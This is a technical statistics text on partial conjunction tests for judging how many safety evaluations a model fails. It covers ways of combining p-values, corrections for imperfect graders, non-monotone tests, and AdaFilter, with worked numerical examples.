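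A p-value of 1 adds nothing to Fisher's sum, but it still adds two degrees of freedom to the chi-squared distribution, as if it had come from a model at the tolerance. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) gives an extreme example in which two of 100 p-values are 0.001, the rest are 1, and Fisher's combined p-value is 1.

Stouffer's rule does worse, because it can't reject if any of the p-values it combines is 1. This is common with small counts, since an evaluation with no unsafe responses has a p-value of 1. If a model is exactly at the tolerance on seven evaluations like these, at least one of them has no unsafe responses 63% of the time. If its true rate on those seven is 0.2%, at least one almost always has none, so Stouffer's rule almost never rejects, whatever the model does on the other three.

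Mid-p-values reduce the problem slightly, because a clean record then counts as 0.93. The benefit can be large when very many tests are combined. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues looked for a computer used in a staged attack on the Los Alamos National Laboratory network by testing whether it had made unexpected new connections. Most possible connections never happened, and each of those had an ordinary p-value of 1. Fisher's rule gave the attacking computer a combined p-value of about 1 and ranked it joint 8,118th of about 18,000. A rule based on the average mid-p-value gave about 10⁻⁷ and ranked it eighth. But in the ten-evaluation example, the mid-p version of Fisher's rule gives 0.43, which is worse than the ordinary version's result.

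### Ignoring or discarding large p-values

One remedy is to multiply only the p-values below a cut-off. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) uses this truncated product in a partial conjunction test and recommends the significance level as the cut-off. The calculation accounts for how many p-values would fall below the cut-off by chance. With a cut-off of 0.05, the test in the example gives a p-value of 0.0065 whether the other six evaluations have two unsafe responses each or none.

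The truncated product needs independent, valid p-values, and it remains valid with small counts. It is also monotone, so the evaluator can drop the r − 1 smallest p-values as usual. Zhao and colleagues object that it only partly solves the problem, because it still calculates the expected number of small p-values as if the passed evaluations were at the tolerance. In their example with 98 p-values of 1, it gives a p-value of 0.999.

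Zhao and colleagues' method discards every p-value above a cut-off τ, divides the others by τ, and combines them without counting the discarded evaluations. With τ = 0.5, the two p-values of 0.001 in their example become 0.002, and Fisher's rule gives 0.00005. The method requires independent p-values and a stronger condition than ordinary validity, namely that under the null, p/τ is a valid p-value given that p is at most τ. They prove that standard one-sided tests with continuous data meet this stronger condition.

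Dividing p-values by the cut-off they passed fails for small counts. With 200 responses, a 1% tolerance and a cut-off of 0.5, a result passes if at least three responses are unsafe. A model whose unsafe rate is exactly 1% gives three or more 32% of the time. Six unsafe responses have a p-value of 0.016, which is rescaled to 0.016/0.5 = 0.032. But among results that pass the cut-off, six or more unsafe responses occur 5.0% of the time, so 0.032 is too small.

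The evaluator can fix this by setting the cut-off at a value the p-value can take. They keep evaluations with at least three unsafe responses and divide each p-value by 0.323, the probability of three or more unsafe responses when the true rate equals the tolerance. The adjusted p-values are also valid for safer models, because a lower true rate makes large counts rarer even among results with at least three unsafe responses. Fisher's method then gives a p-value of 0.0017 for the two evaluations with seven unsafe responses each.

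These are the results for the example with six clean evaluations:

| Rule at r = 3 | p-value | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 1 | independence |
| Fisher with mid-p-values and the bound | 0.43 | independence |
| Fisher | 0.15 | independence |
| Bonferroni | 0.034 | none about dependence |
| Simes | 0.017 | independence or PRDS |
| Truncated product, cut-off 0.05 | 0.0065 | independence |
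| Discard and rescale, then Fisher | 0.0017 | independence, attainable cut-off |

Discarding can make a model look better when one of its results gets slightly worse, so the rule isn't monotone. If one of the six clean evaluations had three unsafe responses instead of none, it would pass the cut-off with a rescaled p-value of 1, and the combined p-value would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0083. With two unsafe responses, it would still be discarded.

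Without a monotone rule, the evaluator has to test every group of m − r + 1 evaluations and take the largest combined p-value, rather than just drop the r − 1 smallest p-values. Suppose the three p-values are continuous and equal 0.015, 0.02 and 0.9, with r = 2, τ = 0.5 and Bonferroni's rule. Dropping the smallest leaves 0.02 and 0.9, which gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. But the group with 0.015 and 0.02 gives 2 × 0.015/0.5 = 0.06, so the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. With Fisher's rule, dropping the smallest p-values still leads to the right decision at that level, because each one dropped would add more to the sum than to the threshold.

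The method also loses power when the passed evaluations are exactly at the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues tested the global null on 100 simulated evaluations, 20 of which failed weakly, by one standard error. When the other 80 were one standard error safer than the tolerance, discarding p-values above 0.5 raised the power of Fisher's rule from 0% to 49%. When they were exactly at the tolerance, it lowered the power from 74% to 57%, a larger loss than their description of it as small suggests. Choosing the cut-off from the data, by lowering it in steps and looking only at the p-values already discarded, gave 71% power in the second case and 52% in the first.

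Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, use rescaling to bound the number of failures from above as well as below. For every possible pattern of passes and failures, they combine only the results that point against it, which are high failure rates where the pattern has a pass and low ones where it has a failure. Exactly one pattern is true, so they can test each at the full 5% level. The patterns they don't reject give the range for the number of failures. An evaluator could then conclude, for example, that the model fails at least two evaluations and passes at least four, though the ordinary test can't support the claim about passes.

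### Estimating the null distribution

With enough tests, one can try to estimate how safe the model typically is on the evaluations it passes. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values*, assume normally distributed test scores, estimate the distribution of the true nulls from the low scores, and calculate new p-values from it. They show that these p-values become exact as the number of tests grows for two of their three models. Their method aims to limit the share of false discoveries among many rejections.

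This method doesn't carry over to a partial conjunction test on a few evaluations. Ten scores are too few for the estimate and, more importantly, the new p-values are exact only on average over the passed evaluations. Suppose a model is typically one standard error safer than the tolerance, and the method estimates this perfectly. An evaluation exactly at the tolerance then gets a p-value of 0.05 or less 26% of the time. A partial conjunction test must keep its guarantee for that evaluation too.

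### Imperfect graders

All of this assumes that someone can tell which responses are unsafe. In practice, another language model often does the grading. Suppose the grader catches a share s = 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f = 2% of the safe ones. If the model's true failure rate is R, the share of flagged responses is

$$f + (s - f)R.$$

Because the grader makes mistakes, a model exactly at the 1% tolerance has 2.88% of its responses flagged on average. An evaluator who ignores these mistakes and rejects when six or more of 200 responses are flagged will fail this model 52% of the time.

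Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Noisy but Valid* by adjusting the tolerance. They test whether a model is safe enough to certify, so their null hypothesis is that it is unsafe, but the same correction works when the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. The evaluator then tests whether the flagged share is above 2.88% instead of 1%. This test is valid if s and f are known exactly.

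A test that uses an imperfect grader needs more data, because a true failure rate of 3% raises the share of flagged responses only to 4.64%, and the false flags add noise. By the normal approximation, reaching 80% power at the 5% level takes about 660 responses, 2.8 times as many as with a perfect grader.

Usually s and f aren't known, and the evaluator has to estimate them from responses that people have labelled. Writing t for the tolerance and t′ for the shifted one, and turning Feng and colleagues' threshold round for our null, the test rejects if the flagged share is above

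$$t' + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{t'(1-t')}{n} + \frac{t^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-t)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}},$$

where n is the number of responses the grader has judged, and people have labelled n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe ones. More automatic grading shrinks only the first term. With 100 safe responses labelled by people, the last term alone limits the power at a true rate of 3% to about 35%, however many responses the grader judges. Reaching 80% takes at least 380 labelled safe responses. People could have tested the model directly with 301.

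When failures are rare, using a cheap grader may be no better than testing the human labels directly. With s = 90% and a 1% tolerance, the corrected test can beat a direct test on the human labels only if f is below about 0.7%. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a 25% tolerance, which makes the requirement on f much easier to meet. Even there, they find a clear gap between the practical test and an ideal one that knows s and f.

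The threshold also relies on a normal approximation, which can be badly wrong here. If f is 2%, there is a 13% chance that the grader wrongly flags none of the 100 labelled safe responses. The estimate of f and its estimated error are then both zero, and with 10,000 graded responses the test is almost certain to fail a model that is exactly at the tolerance. Its false-alarm rate is therefore at least 13%. It is safer to use exact upper confidence limits for s and f and subtract their error probability from the 5%. With no wrong flags in 100, the 97.5% upper limit for f is 3.6%. If the evaluator also assumes the worst case for s, which is 100%, the shifted tolerance is 4.6%. The evaluator then runs the test itself at the remaining 2.5% level.

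The resulting base p-values can go into a partial conjunction test like any others if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled responses as on the new ones. Evaluations that share one set of human labels also share its errors, so the evaluator needs a rule that allows for dependence.

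## Tests that recover power for a single model

No monotone way of combining the p-values can recover the power that the standard tests lose on weak failures, but Wang and Owen's proof of this shows where tests could still gain power. The proof converts any valid monotone test into one that is built from groups of m − r + 1 evaluations and rejects at least as often.

### The limit on monotone tests

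Take six evaluations and r = 3, and let f be any valid monotone p-value for the partial conjunction null. Choose four of the evaluations, keep their p-values as they are, and let the other two shrink towards zero. Because f is monotone, it can only fall. Its limit is

$$g_U(p_U) = \inf_{p_{-U}} f(p_1, \dots, p_6),$$

where U is the chosen group of four and $p_{-U}$ stands for the other two p-values.

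This limit depends only on the four p-values, and it must be a valid p-value for the global null in that group. If it weren't, some model that passes all four evaluations would give a limit of 0.05 or less more than 5% of the time. Suppose that model fails the other two evaluations so badly that their p-values are practically zero. Then f is practically equal to its limit, so the original test also rejects more than 5% of the time for a model that fails only two evaluations, which contradicts the validity of f.

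The largest of the 15 limits, one for each group of four, is then a valid p-value for the partial conjunction null. The argument about groups is the same as before. None of the limits is larger than f, so the new test rejects whenever the original one does.

The proof assumes that the p-values are independent or PRDS, that failures can be arbitrarily strong, and that a p-value is never exactly zero. Safety evaluations come close enough to meeting the last two assumptions. With 200 responses and a tolerance of 1%, the smallest possible p-value is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which occurs when every response is unsafe.

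A second theorem covers the opposite direction. One test beats another if it is at least as powerful everywhere and more powerful somewhere. If no valid test of the global null beats the rule used in every group, then no monotone test beats the combined test, provided that two conditions hold. The combined p-value must go to zero when any r of the base p-values do, and two rules with the same power against every pattern of failures must be the same rule.

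If the evaluator wants a monotone test that treats all evaluations alike, the only tests worth considering are Benjamini and Heller's, which drop the r − 1 smallest p-values. To get more power from the same p-values, the evaluator must either give up monotonicity or use what they know about particular evaluations, such as which ones share prompts.

### Rejecting when two p-values are close together

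Wang and Owen's odd test for two evaluations rejects when both p-values are at most 0.05 or both are at least 0.95. It is part of a larger test, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals of width 0.05 and rejects whenever both p-values fall in the same interval. If a model is exactly at the tolerance on one evaluation, its p-value there has a 5% chance of falling in the same interval as the other p-value. The false-alarm rate is therefore exactly 5%, however badly the model fails the other evaluation.

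Like the smaller test, the full one can wrongly declare that very safe models fail. If a model is two standard errors safer than the tolerance on both evaluations, there is a 43% chance that the test declares it fails both. Keeping only the ten intervals below 0.5 fixes this. With normally distributed scores, a model safer than the tolerance is less likely to land in any of these intervals than a model exactly at the tolerance, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%.

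The next table compares the repaired test with the standard one at the 5% level, for two independent evaluations that the model fails equally strongly. Both tests use one-sided p-values.

| Strength of each failure (standard errors) | Standard test | Ten intervals below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 2 | 41% | 43% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% |

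The gain in power is small, and it is largest where both tests have very little power. When a model fails two evaluations by one standard error each, the better test still misses this 89% of the time.

In return, the evaluator has to accept very strange conclusions. P-values of 0.46 and 0.49 lead to the conclusion that the model fails both evaluations, but 0.04 and 0.06 don't, because they fall in different intervals. P-values of 0.06 and 0.09 also lead to rejection, but if the model did worse on the first evaluation and its p-value fell to 0.04, the result would no longer be rejection.

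Wang and Owen prove that this kind of improvement is always possible for independent p-values when r is at least 2, whatever the number of evaluations. The best monotone test can be changed to also reject in a small region where all the p-values are large, without exceeding the 5% limit. They conclude that comparing power only makes sense among reasonable tests, and they exclude tests modified this way.

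### The case against such tests

Perlman and Wu (1999) make the sharpest criticism of such tests in *The Emperor's New Tests*. One of their examples is the problem in the table, where the null is that at least one of two true means is zero or below. In 1989, Berger had proposed two tests for this problem that are more powerful than the standard one everywhere. The first can reject when both scores are barely above zero. The second can also reject when both are below zero, and with more than two means it can lead to the conclusion that all of them are positive when every observed mean is negative. In a safety suite, an evaluator using it could conclude that a model fails every evaluation when all its scores are better than the tolerance.

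Perlman and Wu don't dispute the false-alarm rates. They argue, following the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a scientific test should assess the evidence in the data, and that a more powerful test can do this worse. In their example, a single observation is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 under the null, and from between 0.99 and 1 under the alternative. A test that rejects for any value above 0.95 has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 100%, so no test at that level is more powerful. But if the observation is 0.97, this test rejects the null in favour of an alternative under which 0.97 is impossible.

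Perlman and Wu also point out that the new tests are better only if we treat all false-alarm rates up to 5% as equally good. The standard test raises fewer false alarms for almost every model in the null, so someone who counts both kinds of error can't say that the new tests beat it. If the power is too low, they recommend collecting more data.

### Miles and Chambaz's minimax test

Miles and Chambaz (2021) defend a test of this kind in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*. In mediation analysis, researchers ask whether a treatment affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. For example, a therapy might improve patients' memory, which might then raise their self-esteem. The path exists only if both links do, so testing for it is a partial conjunction test with r = m = 2.

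Their null hypothesis for each link is that the effect is exactly zero, tested against effects in either direction. They apply the test with all 20 intervals to two-sided p-values. Keeping the intervals above 0.5 is safe here because the effect is exactly zero whenever a null is true, so its p-value is always uniformly distributed.

Miles and Chambaz prove that the test is minimax optimal, which means that no valid test has a higher minimum power across all pairs of real effects. That minimum is only 5%, compared with 0.25% for the standard test. It can't be higher because two extremely small effects give almost the same data as no effects at all.

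They also prove that any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly 5% throughout the null must sometimes give these strange verdicts, rejecting even when a score is arbitrarily close to zero. Their test is the only exact one with a certain natural symmetry and shape.

The test has several practical limits:

- Its false-alarm rate is exact only at levels such as 1/20 or 1/100, where one divided by the level is a whole number. A version for other levels is slightly conservative, by at most 0.0006 for levels below 5%.
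- Rejecting at a strict level doesn't guarantee rejecting at a looser one. With p-values of 0.4 and 0.571, the test rejects at level 1/3 but not at level 1/2.
- It therefore has no ordinary p-value. Miles and Chambaz construct a substitute from the share of levels at which the test doesn't reject, but they only conjecture that it is valid, and it is conservative.
- It works for two hypotheses only, and they see no obvious way to extend it to three or more.

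Miles and Chambaz argue in defence of their tests that researchers don't have to rely on the test alone. Researchers can decide in advance what size of effect matters and ignore any rejection with a smaller estimate. They can also truncate the test so that it never rejects when either score is within a chosen distance of zero, such as 0.1 standard errors. Truncation reduces power somewhat, and at a distance of 1.96 the truncated test is the same as the standard one. Miles and Chambaz think their tests are best suited to screening many hypotheses, where a rejection only marks something for closer study.

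The result can depend on which test is used. Purely as an illustration, Miles and Chambaz tested whether therapy affects self-esteem through memory, using data on 128 patients with schizophrenia. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.115, while the minimax test rejected at the 5% level, with a substitute p-value of 0.039. Three versions of another test they designed, which minimizes average loss over a range of plausible effects, didn't reject. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which they say may be too small to matter.

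Two other tests were designed to keep most of the power while avoiding some of the oddities. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen's *A Nearly Similar Powerful Test for Mediation* (2020) proposes a test whose false-alarm rate is only close to constant and which doesn't reject when a score is very close to zero. *Improved Tests for Mediation* (2024) proposes a nearly exact test that, if it rejects at a strict level, also rejects at looser ones. Neither test is monotone in the p-values, and no monotone test can beat the standard one.

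For a safety decision, the objections seem stronger than the defence. A developer who disputes a verdict of two failures can point to p-values of 0.46 and 0.49 and ask for the evidence, and the evaluator has no good answer. A rule that lets a model pass by becoming less safe is also a bad basis for a release policy. These objections matter less in screening, where a false lead only means checking the model again.

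### The conditional test, step by step

Liang and colleagues developed a test that works for more than two hypotheses and gives p-values. It estimates the r − 1 strongest effects from the data instead of treating them as infinite.

The simplest method calculates the threshold directly from the estimated effects. Liang and colleagues found that this test was still very conservative when all the effects were near zero. The distribution of the remaining scores depends heavily on the true effects, so even moderate errors in the estimates make the threshold very inaccurate. The researchers reduced this dependence by conditioning on the largest scores, which means comparing the data only with hypothetical data that have the same largest scores.

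The test assumes m independent, normally distributed scores, each measured in standard errors from its null value. It goes like this:

1. Sort the scores by size, ignoring their signs, and set aside the r − 1 largest.
2. Combine the other m − r + 1 scores with Fisher's or Simes' rule, as in the standard test.
3. Pretend that the r − 1 largest scores are the true effects behind them and that all the other effects are zero.
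4. Under this assumption, calculate how likely a combined result at least this extreme would be, given the r − 1 largest scores. This probability is the unadjusted p-value.
5. Compare it with a level slightly below 5%, chosen so that the highest false-alarm rate anywhere in the null is 5%.

Step 5 is needed because the estimates in step 3 aren't perfect, and the unadjusted test has slightly too many false alarms for some models. For two or three hypotheses, the adjusted level is 0.0425. Liang and colleagues found it by simulating the test and searching the null for the worst case, which occurs when each real effect is about two standard errors.

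For r = m = 2, there is a formula. Let t be the size of the larger score and s the size of the smaller one. The unadjusted p-value is wA + (1 − w)B, where

$$A = \frac{2\,(\Phi(t) - \Phi(s))}{2\Phi(t) - 1}, \qquad B = \frac{\tfrac12 - \Phi(s-t) + \Phi(-s-t) - \Phi(-2t)}{\tfrac12 - \Phi(-2t)},$$

$$w = \frac{\varphi(0)\,(2\Phi(t)-1)}{\varphi(0)\,(2\Phi(t)-1) + \varphi(t)\,(\tfrac12 - \Phi(-2t))},$$

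and φ is the standard normal density. Only one of the two effects is real under the assumption in step 3, and w is the probability that it produced the larger score. A is the probability that the smaller score is at least s in that case, and B is the same probability if the real effect produced the smaller score.

Suppose the scores are 2.2 and 1.9. Their two-sided p-values are 0.028 and 0.057, so the standard test narrowly fails to reject. In the conditional test, w is 0.956, A is 0.030 and B is 0.236. The p-value is 0.956 × 0.030 + 0.044 × 0.236, or about 0.039. This is below 0.0425, so the conditional test rejects.

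Most of the difference comes from A. The standard test uses the 5.7% probability that a score with no effect behind it is beyond 1.9. But the smaller score can't be beyond 2.2, and a score with no effect behind it falls between 1.9 and 2.2 only about 3% of the time.

This is also why the conditional test isn't monotone. If the larger score rises from 2.2 to 3 and the other stays at 1.9, the p-value rises to 0.059 and the test no longer rejects. The p-value approaches zero as the two scores get closer, however weak they are. Scores of 0.31 and 0.30 have ordinary p-values of about 0.76 each, but their conditional p-value is 0.031. Perlman and Wu's objection therefore also applies to this test, although it is harder to see in the formula than in a row of intervals.

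### How much power it gains

The formula makes it possible to compare the three tests for r = m = 2, with two-sided p-values and two equally strong effects:

| Strength of each effect (standard errors) | Standard test | Minimax test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0.25% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 72% | 73% | 71% |

The conditional test more than doubles the power for two effects of one standard error, but only to 7%. For strong effects it has slightly less power than the standard test because its level is adjusted. A safety evaluator who uses one-sided p-values with the standard test gets power of 6.7%, 41% and 83% in the last three rows. This is nearly all of the conditional test's gain for the weakest effects, and a much larger gain for stronger ones.

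The relative gains can be larger with more hypotheses. In simulations with three hypotheses, Liang and colleagues found that the conditional test was almost as powerful as their idealized test, which knows the true sizes of the strongest effects. They also applied it to four studies of gene activity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys muscle. For each of 1,871 genes, they tested whether the gene's activity differed between patients and healthy people in at least r of the studies. With Fisher's rule, the conditional test rejected for these shares of the genes at the 5% level:

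- 27.0% for r = 2, which is 15% more genes than the standard test found
- 17.1% for r = 3, or 34% more
- 8.3% for r = 4, or 84% more.

With Simes' rule, the increases were 18%, 39% and 66%. The last figure is puzzling because at r = 4 both standard tests depend only on the largest p-value and should find the same genes. Both conditional tests found 8.3%, so the two increases should match. Also, nobody knows which genes really differ, so a higher share of rejections isn't quite the same as more power.

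### Whether safety evaluations meet its requirements

The number of evaluations is the smallest obstacle. Liang and colleagues calculated the adjusted levels in advance for up to five hypotheses and published code for finding more. Calculating a p-value means considering every way the r − 1 largest scores could be assigned to the m evaluations. With ten evaluations, there are 90 ways for r = 3 and 5,040 for r = 5, so the calculation is easy when r is small. For larger suites, Liang and colleagues suggest using the unadjusted p-value, which produces only slightly more false alarms than the chosen level allows.

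The direction of the test is a harder problem. Liang and colleagues say that a one-sided version is possible, but they work with two-sided tests of an effect that is exactly zero. Unmodified, their test counts an evaluation as a failure when the model is much safer than the tolerance. Sorting the scores from worst to best without changing the other steps doesn't fix this. If both scores are about two standard errors better than the tolerance and differ by only 0.02, this version gives a p-value of about 0.024, so an excellent model counts as failing both evaluations. A one-sided test should not reject in such cases, and using one would require recalculating the adjusted levels for models safer than the tolerance.

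The scores also need a known distribution. Liang and colleagues found that the test kept its false-alarm rate when the scores followed a t-distribution with at least five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. Counts of rare failures cause a different problem because they often tie. With 200 responses per evaluation and a tolerance of 1%, a model exactly at the tolerance on two evaluations has a 21% chance of giving the same number of unsafe responses on both. If the evaluator converts the exact p-values to normal scores, almost every tie gives a conditional p-value of zero. The false-alarm rate is then around four times the 5% limit, even though the two evaluations are independent.

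Independence matters more here than for the standard test, which is valid under any dependence at r = m. The conditional test and the tests with intervals can fail a model because its scores are unusually close together, and shared prompts bring scores closer together. In the extreme case, two evaluations give identical results, as DeepSeek-V3's repeated runs did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. A model exactly at the tolerance then fails the standard test 5% of the time but fails the conditional test every time. A shared batch of hard prompts, or a grader whose strictness varies from run to run, causes a milder version of the same problem.

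The conditional test could suit a small suite in which every evaluation has its own prompts, its own responses and several hundred results, with a tolerance high enough that the counts are roughly normal, but it would still need a one-sided version. Researchers may have to build their own remedies even for problems closer to the original one. Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025) test which parts of a whole, such as the species of microbe in a gut sample, help to predict a disease, in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*. Although Janson also co-wrote the paper on the conditional test, they introduce methods specific to this problem, and claim only that these methods partly overcome the conservativeness.

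### Using what is known about shared data

The other way to gain power is to combine p-values using more than one rule, while keeping the test monotone. An evaluator who knows which evaluations are independent can use Fisher's rule for the independent p-values and a more cautious rule for the rest, as Wang and Owen did for the anticoagulant trials.

The 18 subgroups in those trials come from eight ways of dividing the patients, six with two subgroups and two with three. Within the division by age, for example, Fisher's rule combines p-values of 0.0093 and 0.000066 into 0.0000094. For r = 1, Bonferroni's rule then multiplies the smallest of the eight combined p-values by eight.

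For larger r, Wang and Owen have to find which set of remaining subgroups gives the largest p-value. At r = 8, they leave out seven subgroups. The p-value is largest when they take one from each of seven divisions, so that only the division with the largest combined p-value, 0.000053, stays complete. Multiplying that by eight gives 0.00042, compared with 0.0055 for Bonferroni's rule on all the subgroups.

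At r = 9 they can take one subgroup from every division. In six of the eight divisions there is then only one p-value left and nothing for Fisher's rule to combine. The result jumps to 0.019, not much better than Bonferroni's 0.024. At r = 12, the new method is even slightly worse, with 0.046 against 0.044. This is why all that extra evidence doesn't raise the number of subgroups for which they can establish a difference. (They give the lower limit for the share of subgroups as 0.72, which would be 13 of 18, but their p-values support only 12, or 0.67.)

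In most safety suites, evaluations within a block share prompts or responses, and different blocks are independent because they share no data. The evaluator should therefore use Bonferroni's rule within each block and Fisher's rule across blocks. Bonferroni's rule gives a valid p-value for each block however its evaluations depend on each other, and Fisher's rule can then combine these p-values because they are independent.

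Suppose the six evaluations in the running example come from three separate sets of prompts, and a grader checks each response for two hazards:

| Prompt set | First hazard | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.64 |

For r = 1, Bonferroni's rule gives 0.008 for set A, 0.022 for set B and 0.06 for set C. Fisher's rule combines these into 0.0008.

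For r = 3, the evaluator has to check all 15 groups of four. The rule treats the evaluations differently, so dropping the two smallest p-values may not give the largest combined p-value. Dropping 0.004 and 0.011 gives 0.010, but the largest value, 0.034, comes from dropping 0.011 and 0.03, the strongest evidence from sets B and C. The p-values for the three sets are then 0.008, 0.21 and 0.64, which Fisher's rule combines into 0.034.

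| r | Bonferroni | Blocks | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.0058 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0145 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.088 |

Bonferroni's rule alone establishes one failure, and the block method establishes three. Fisher's rule also gives three, but it isn't valid here because it treats all six evaluations as independent.

The result depends on which sets of prompts the small p-values come from. If 0.004 and 0.011 came from one set, 0.018 and 0.03 from another, and 0.21 and 0.64 from the third, the p-value for r = 3 would be 0.079, and the method would establish only two failures. With r = 3, a group of four evaluations can leave out a whole set of prompts, which here removes both of the smallest p-values. Small p-values count for more when they are spread over several independent sets, because one unlucky draw of prompts could explain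 them if they all came from the same set.

The evaluator has to define the blocks from how the data were collected, before seeing any scores. Even with separate prompts, all the evaluations belong to one block if a single grading run covers them and the grader's strictness varies from run to run, or if the evaluator corrects every score with the same human-labelled responses. The method then reduces to Bonferroni's rule. The evaluator can avoid this by grading each block in a separate run and using a separate set of labelled responses for each, though that makes the labelling more expensive.

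## Testing many models or hazards at once

A developer may have hundreds of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and want to know which fail at least r of the same m evaluations. Or it may sort its prompts into thousands of families and ask, for each family, whether one model fails in at least r of m languages. Geneticists ask similar questions about thousands of genes across several studies, and statisticians developed most of the methods below for such data. In this section, a unit is one checkpoint, prompt family or gene, and each unit has its own m base p-values and its own partial conjunction null.

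The standard test has to allow for the least favourable case, a model that fails r − 1 evaluations overwhelmingly. Estimating roughly how common this case is takes results from many models or hazards. If most of 1,000 checkpoints have no small p-values, few of them can be such models, and a test can use this information.

### Two error rates

Testing 1,000 checkpoints at the 5% level could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. Let R be the number of units a procedure rejects and V the number of those rejections that are false. Statisticians usually limit one of two error rates:

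$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection. The simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is to divide 0.05 by the number of units. With 1,000 checkpoints, a checkpoint's null hypothesis is rejected only if its partial conjunction p-value is at most 0.00005. This is a Bonferroni correction across units, in addition to the rule that combines the p-values within each unit.

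The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false. It is usually limited with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of the M units, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/M, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Limiting the FDR is more lenient than limiting the chance of any false rejection, and it suits a list of checkpoints for closer study. The 5% limit applies to the expected share of false alarms on the list, not to each checkpoint's chance of being one, which is higher for borderline checkpoints than for extreme ones.

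The straightforward method is to calculate a partial conjunction p-value for each unit and then apply one of these corrections. Bogomolov proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate under many kinds of dependence within and between units, provided the rule for combining p-values suits the dependence.

### Why overlapping lists don't work

If each of two evaluations has its own list of significant failures with an FDR of at most 5%, the checkpoints that appear on both lists can still have a much higher FDR. Reporting this overlap is therefore not a substitute for using partial conjunction p-values.

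Suppose 100 of 1,000 checkpoints fail only the first of two evaluations, and another 100 fail only the second, all overwhelmingly. All other results are exactly at the tolerance, and the p-values are independent. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to each evaluation separately then gives two lists of about 105 checkpoints, each with about five false entries, consistent with the 5% level. But about one in nine of the false entries on each list really fails the other evaluation, and so appears on both lists. The lists therefore share at least one checkpoint about 65% of the time. No checkpoint fails both evaluations, so every shared entry is false, and the FDR of the overlap is about 65%.

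### AdaFilter

The plain method avoids this error but is extremely conservative. With 1,000 checkpoints, two evaluations and r = 2, it rejects the null hypothesis for a checkpoint only if both p-values are at most 0.00005. For a checkpoint exactly at the tolerance on both evaluations, this happens 2.5 times in a billion. Even if all 1,000 checkpoints are exactly at the tolerance on both, the chance of any false alarm is 2.5 in a million, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%.

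Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures*, proposed a method called AdaFilter that recovers much of this loss. The version that limits the FWER goes like this:

1. For each unit, multiply the (r − 1)th smallest p-value by m − r + 1. Call the result F, the filter value.
2. Multiply the r-th smallest p-value by the same number. Call this S. It is the partial conjunction p-value from Bonferroni's rule.
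3. For a possible threshold γ, count the units with F below γ. Find the largest γ, up to 0.05, for which γ times this count is at most 0.05.
4. Reject every unit with S below γ.

To limit the FDR instead, step 3 multiplies γ by the count, divides the product by the number of units with S below γ, and again requires the result to be at most 0.05.

S is never smaller than F, so a unit whose F is γ or more can't be rejected at that threshold. It can't cause a false alarm, so the correction doesn't have to allow for it. Dropping units after seeing their results would normally bias the test, but Wang and colleagues prove that this filter doesn't. If a unit fails fewer than r evaluations and gets through the filter, the chance that its S is below γ is still at most γ. With two evaluations, a checkpoint that fails one overwhelmingly and is at the tolerance on the other always gets through, and is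 then rejected with probability γ. A checkpoint at the tolerance on both gets through with probability of about 2γ and is rejected with overall probability γ², so its chance of rejection after the filter is about γ/2.

The next table shows how much this helps one checkpoint that fails both evaluations by three standard errors. The other 999 checkpoints either fail exactly one evaluation by a very wide margin or are at the tolerance on both. The thresholds are approximate because they are calculated using the average of the random count in step 3 instead of the count itself.

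| Other checkpoints that fail exactly one | AdaFilter's threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0048 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 10% |
| 999 | 0.00005 | 3.5% |

The plain method has a threshold of 0.00005 and a power of 3.5% in every row.

Because AdaFilter borrows information across units, a smaller p-value in one unit can stop it from rejecting another. Wang, Gui and colleagues give an example with two units and r = m = 2 in *Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals Using Adaptive Filtering Procedures*, a later version of the paper. The first unit has p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, and the second has 0.5 and 0.9. AdaFilter rejects the first unit because the second doesn't get through the filter. If the second unit's 0.5 falls to 0.01, that unit gets through, the threshold drops to 0.03, and AdaFilter no longer rejects the first. In a safety suite, one checkpoint could be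 cleared because a different one got worse, but never because it got worse itself.

AdaFilter also requires the evaluator to fix r in advance, since testing r = 1, 2, 3 and so on needs a further correction that the plain method doesn't need. The evaluations of each unit must be independent, and the proof for the FWER also requires independence between units. With 1,000 units and a nominal FDR of 5%, Wang and colleagues prove only that the FDR is at most 37%. They prove the 5% limit only as the number of units grows, and only if most pairs of units are nearly independent.

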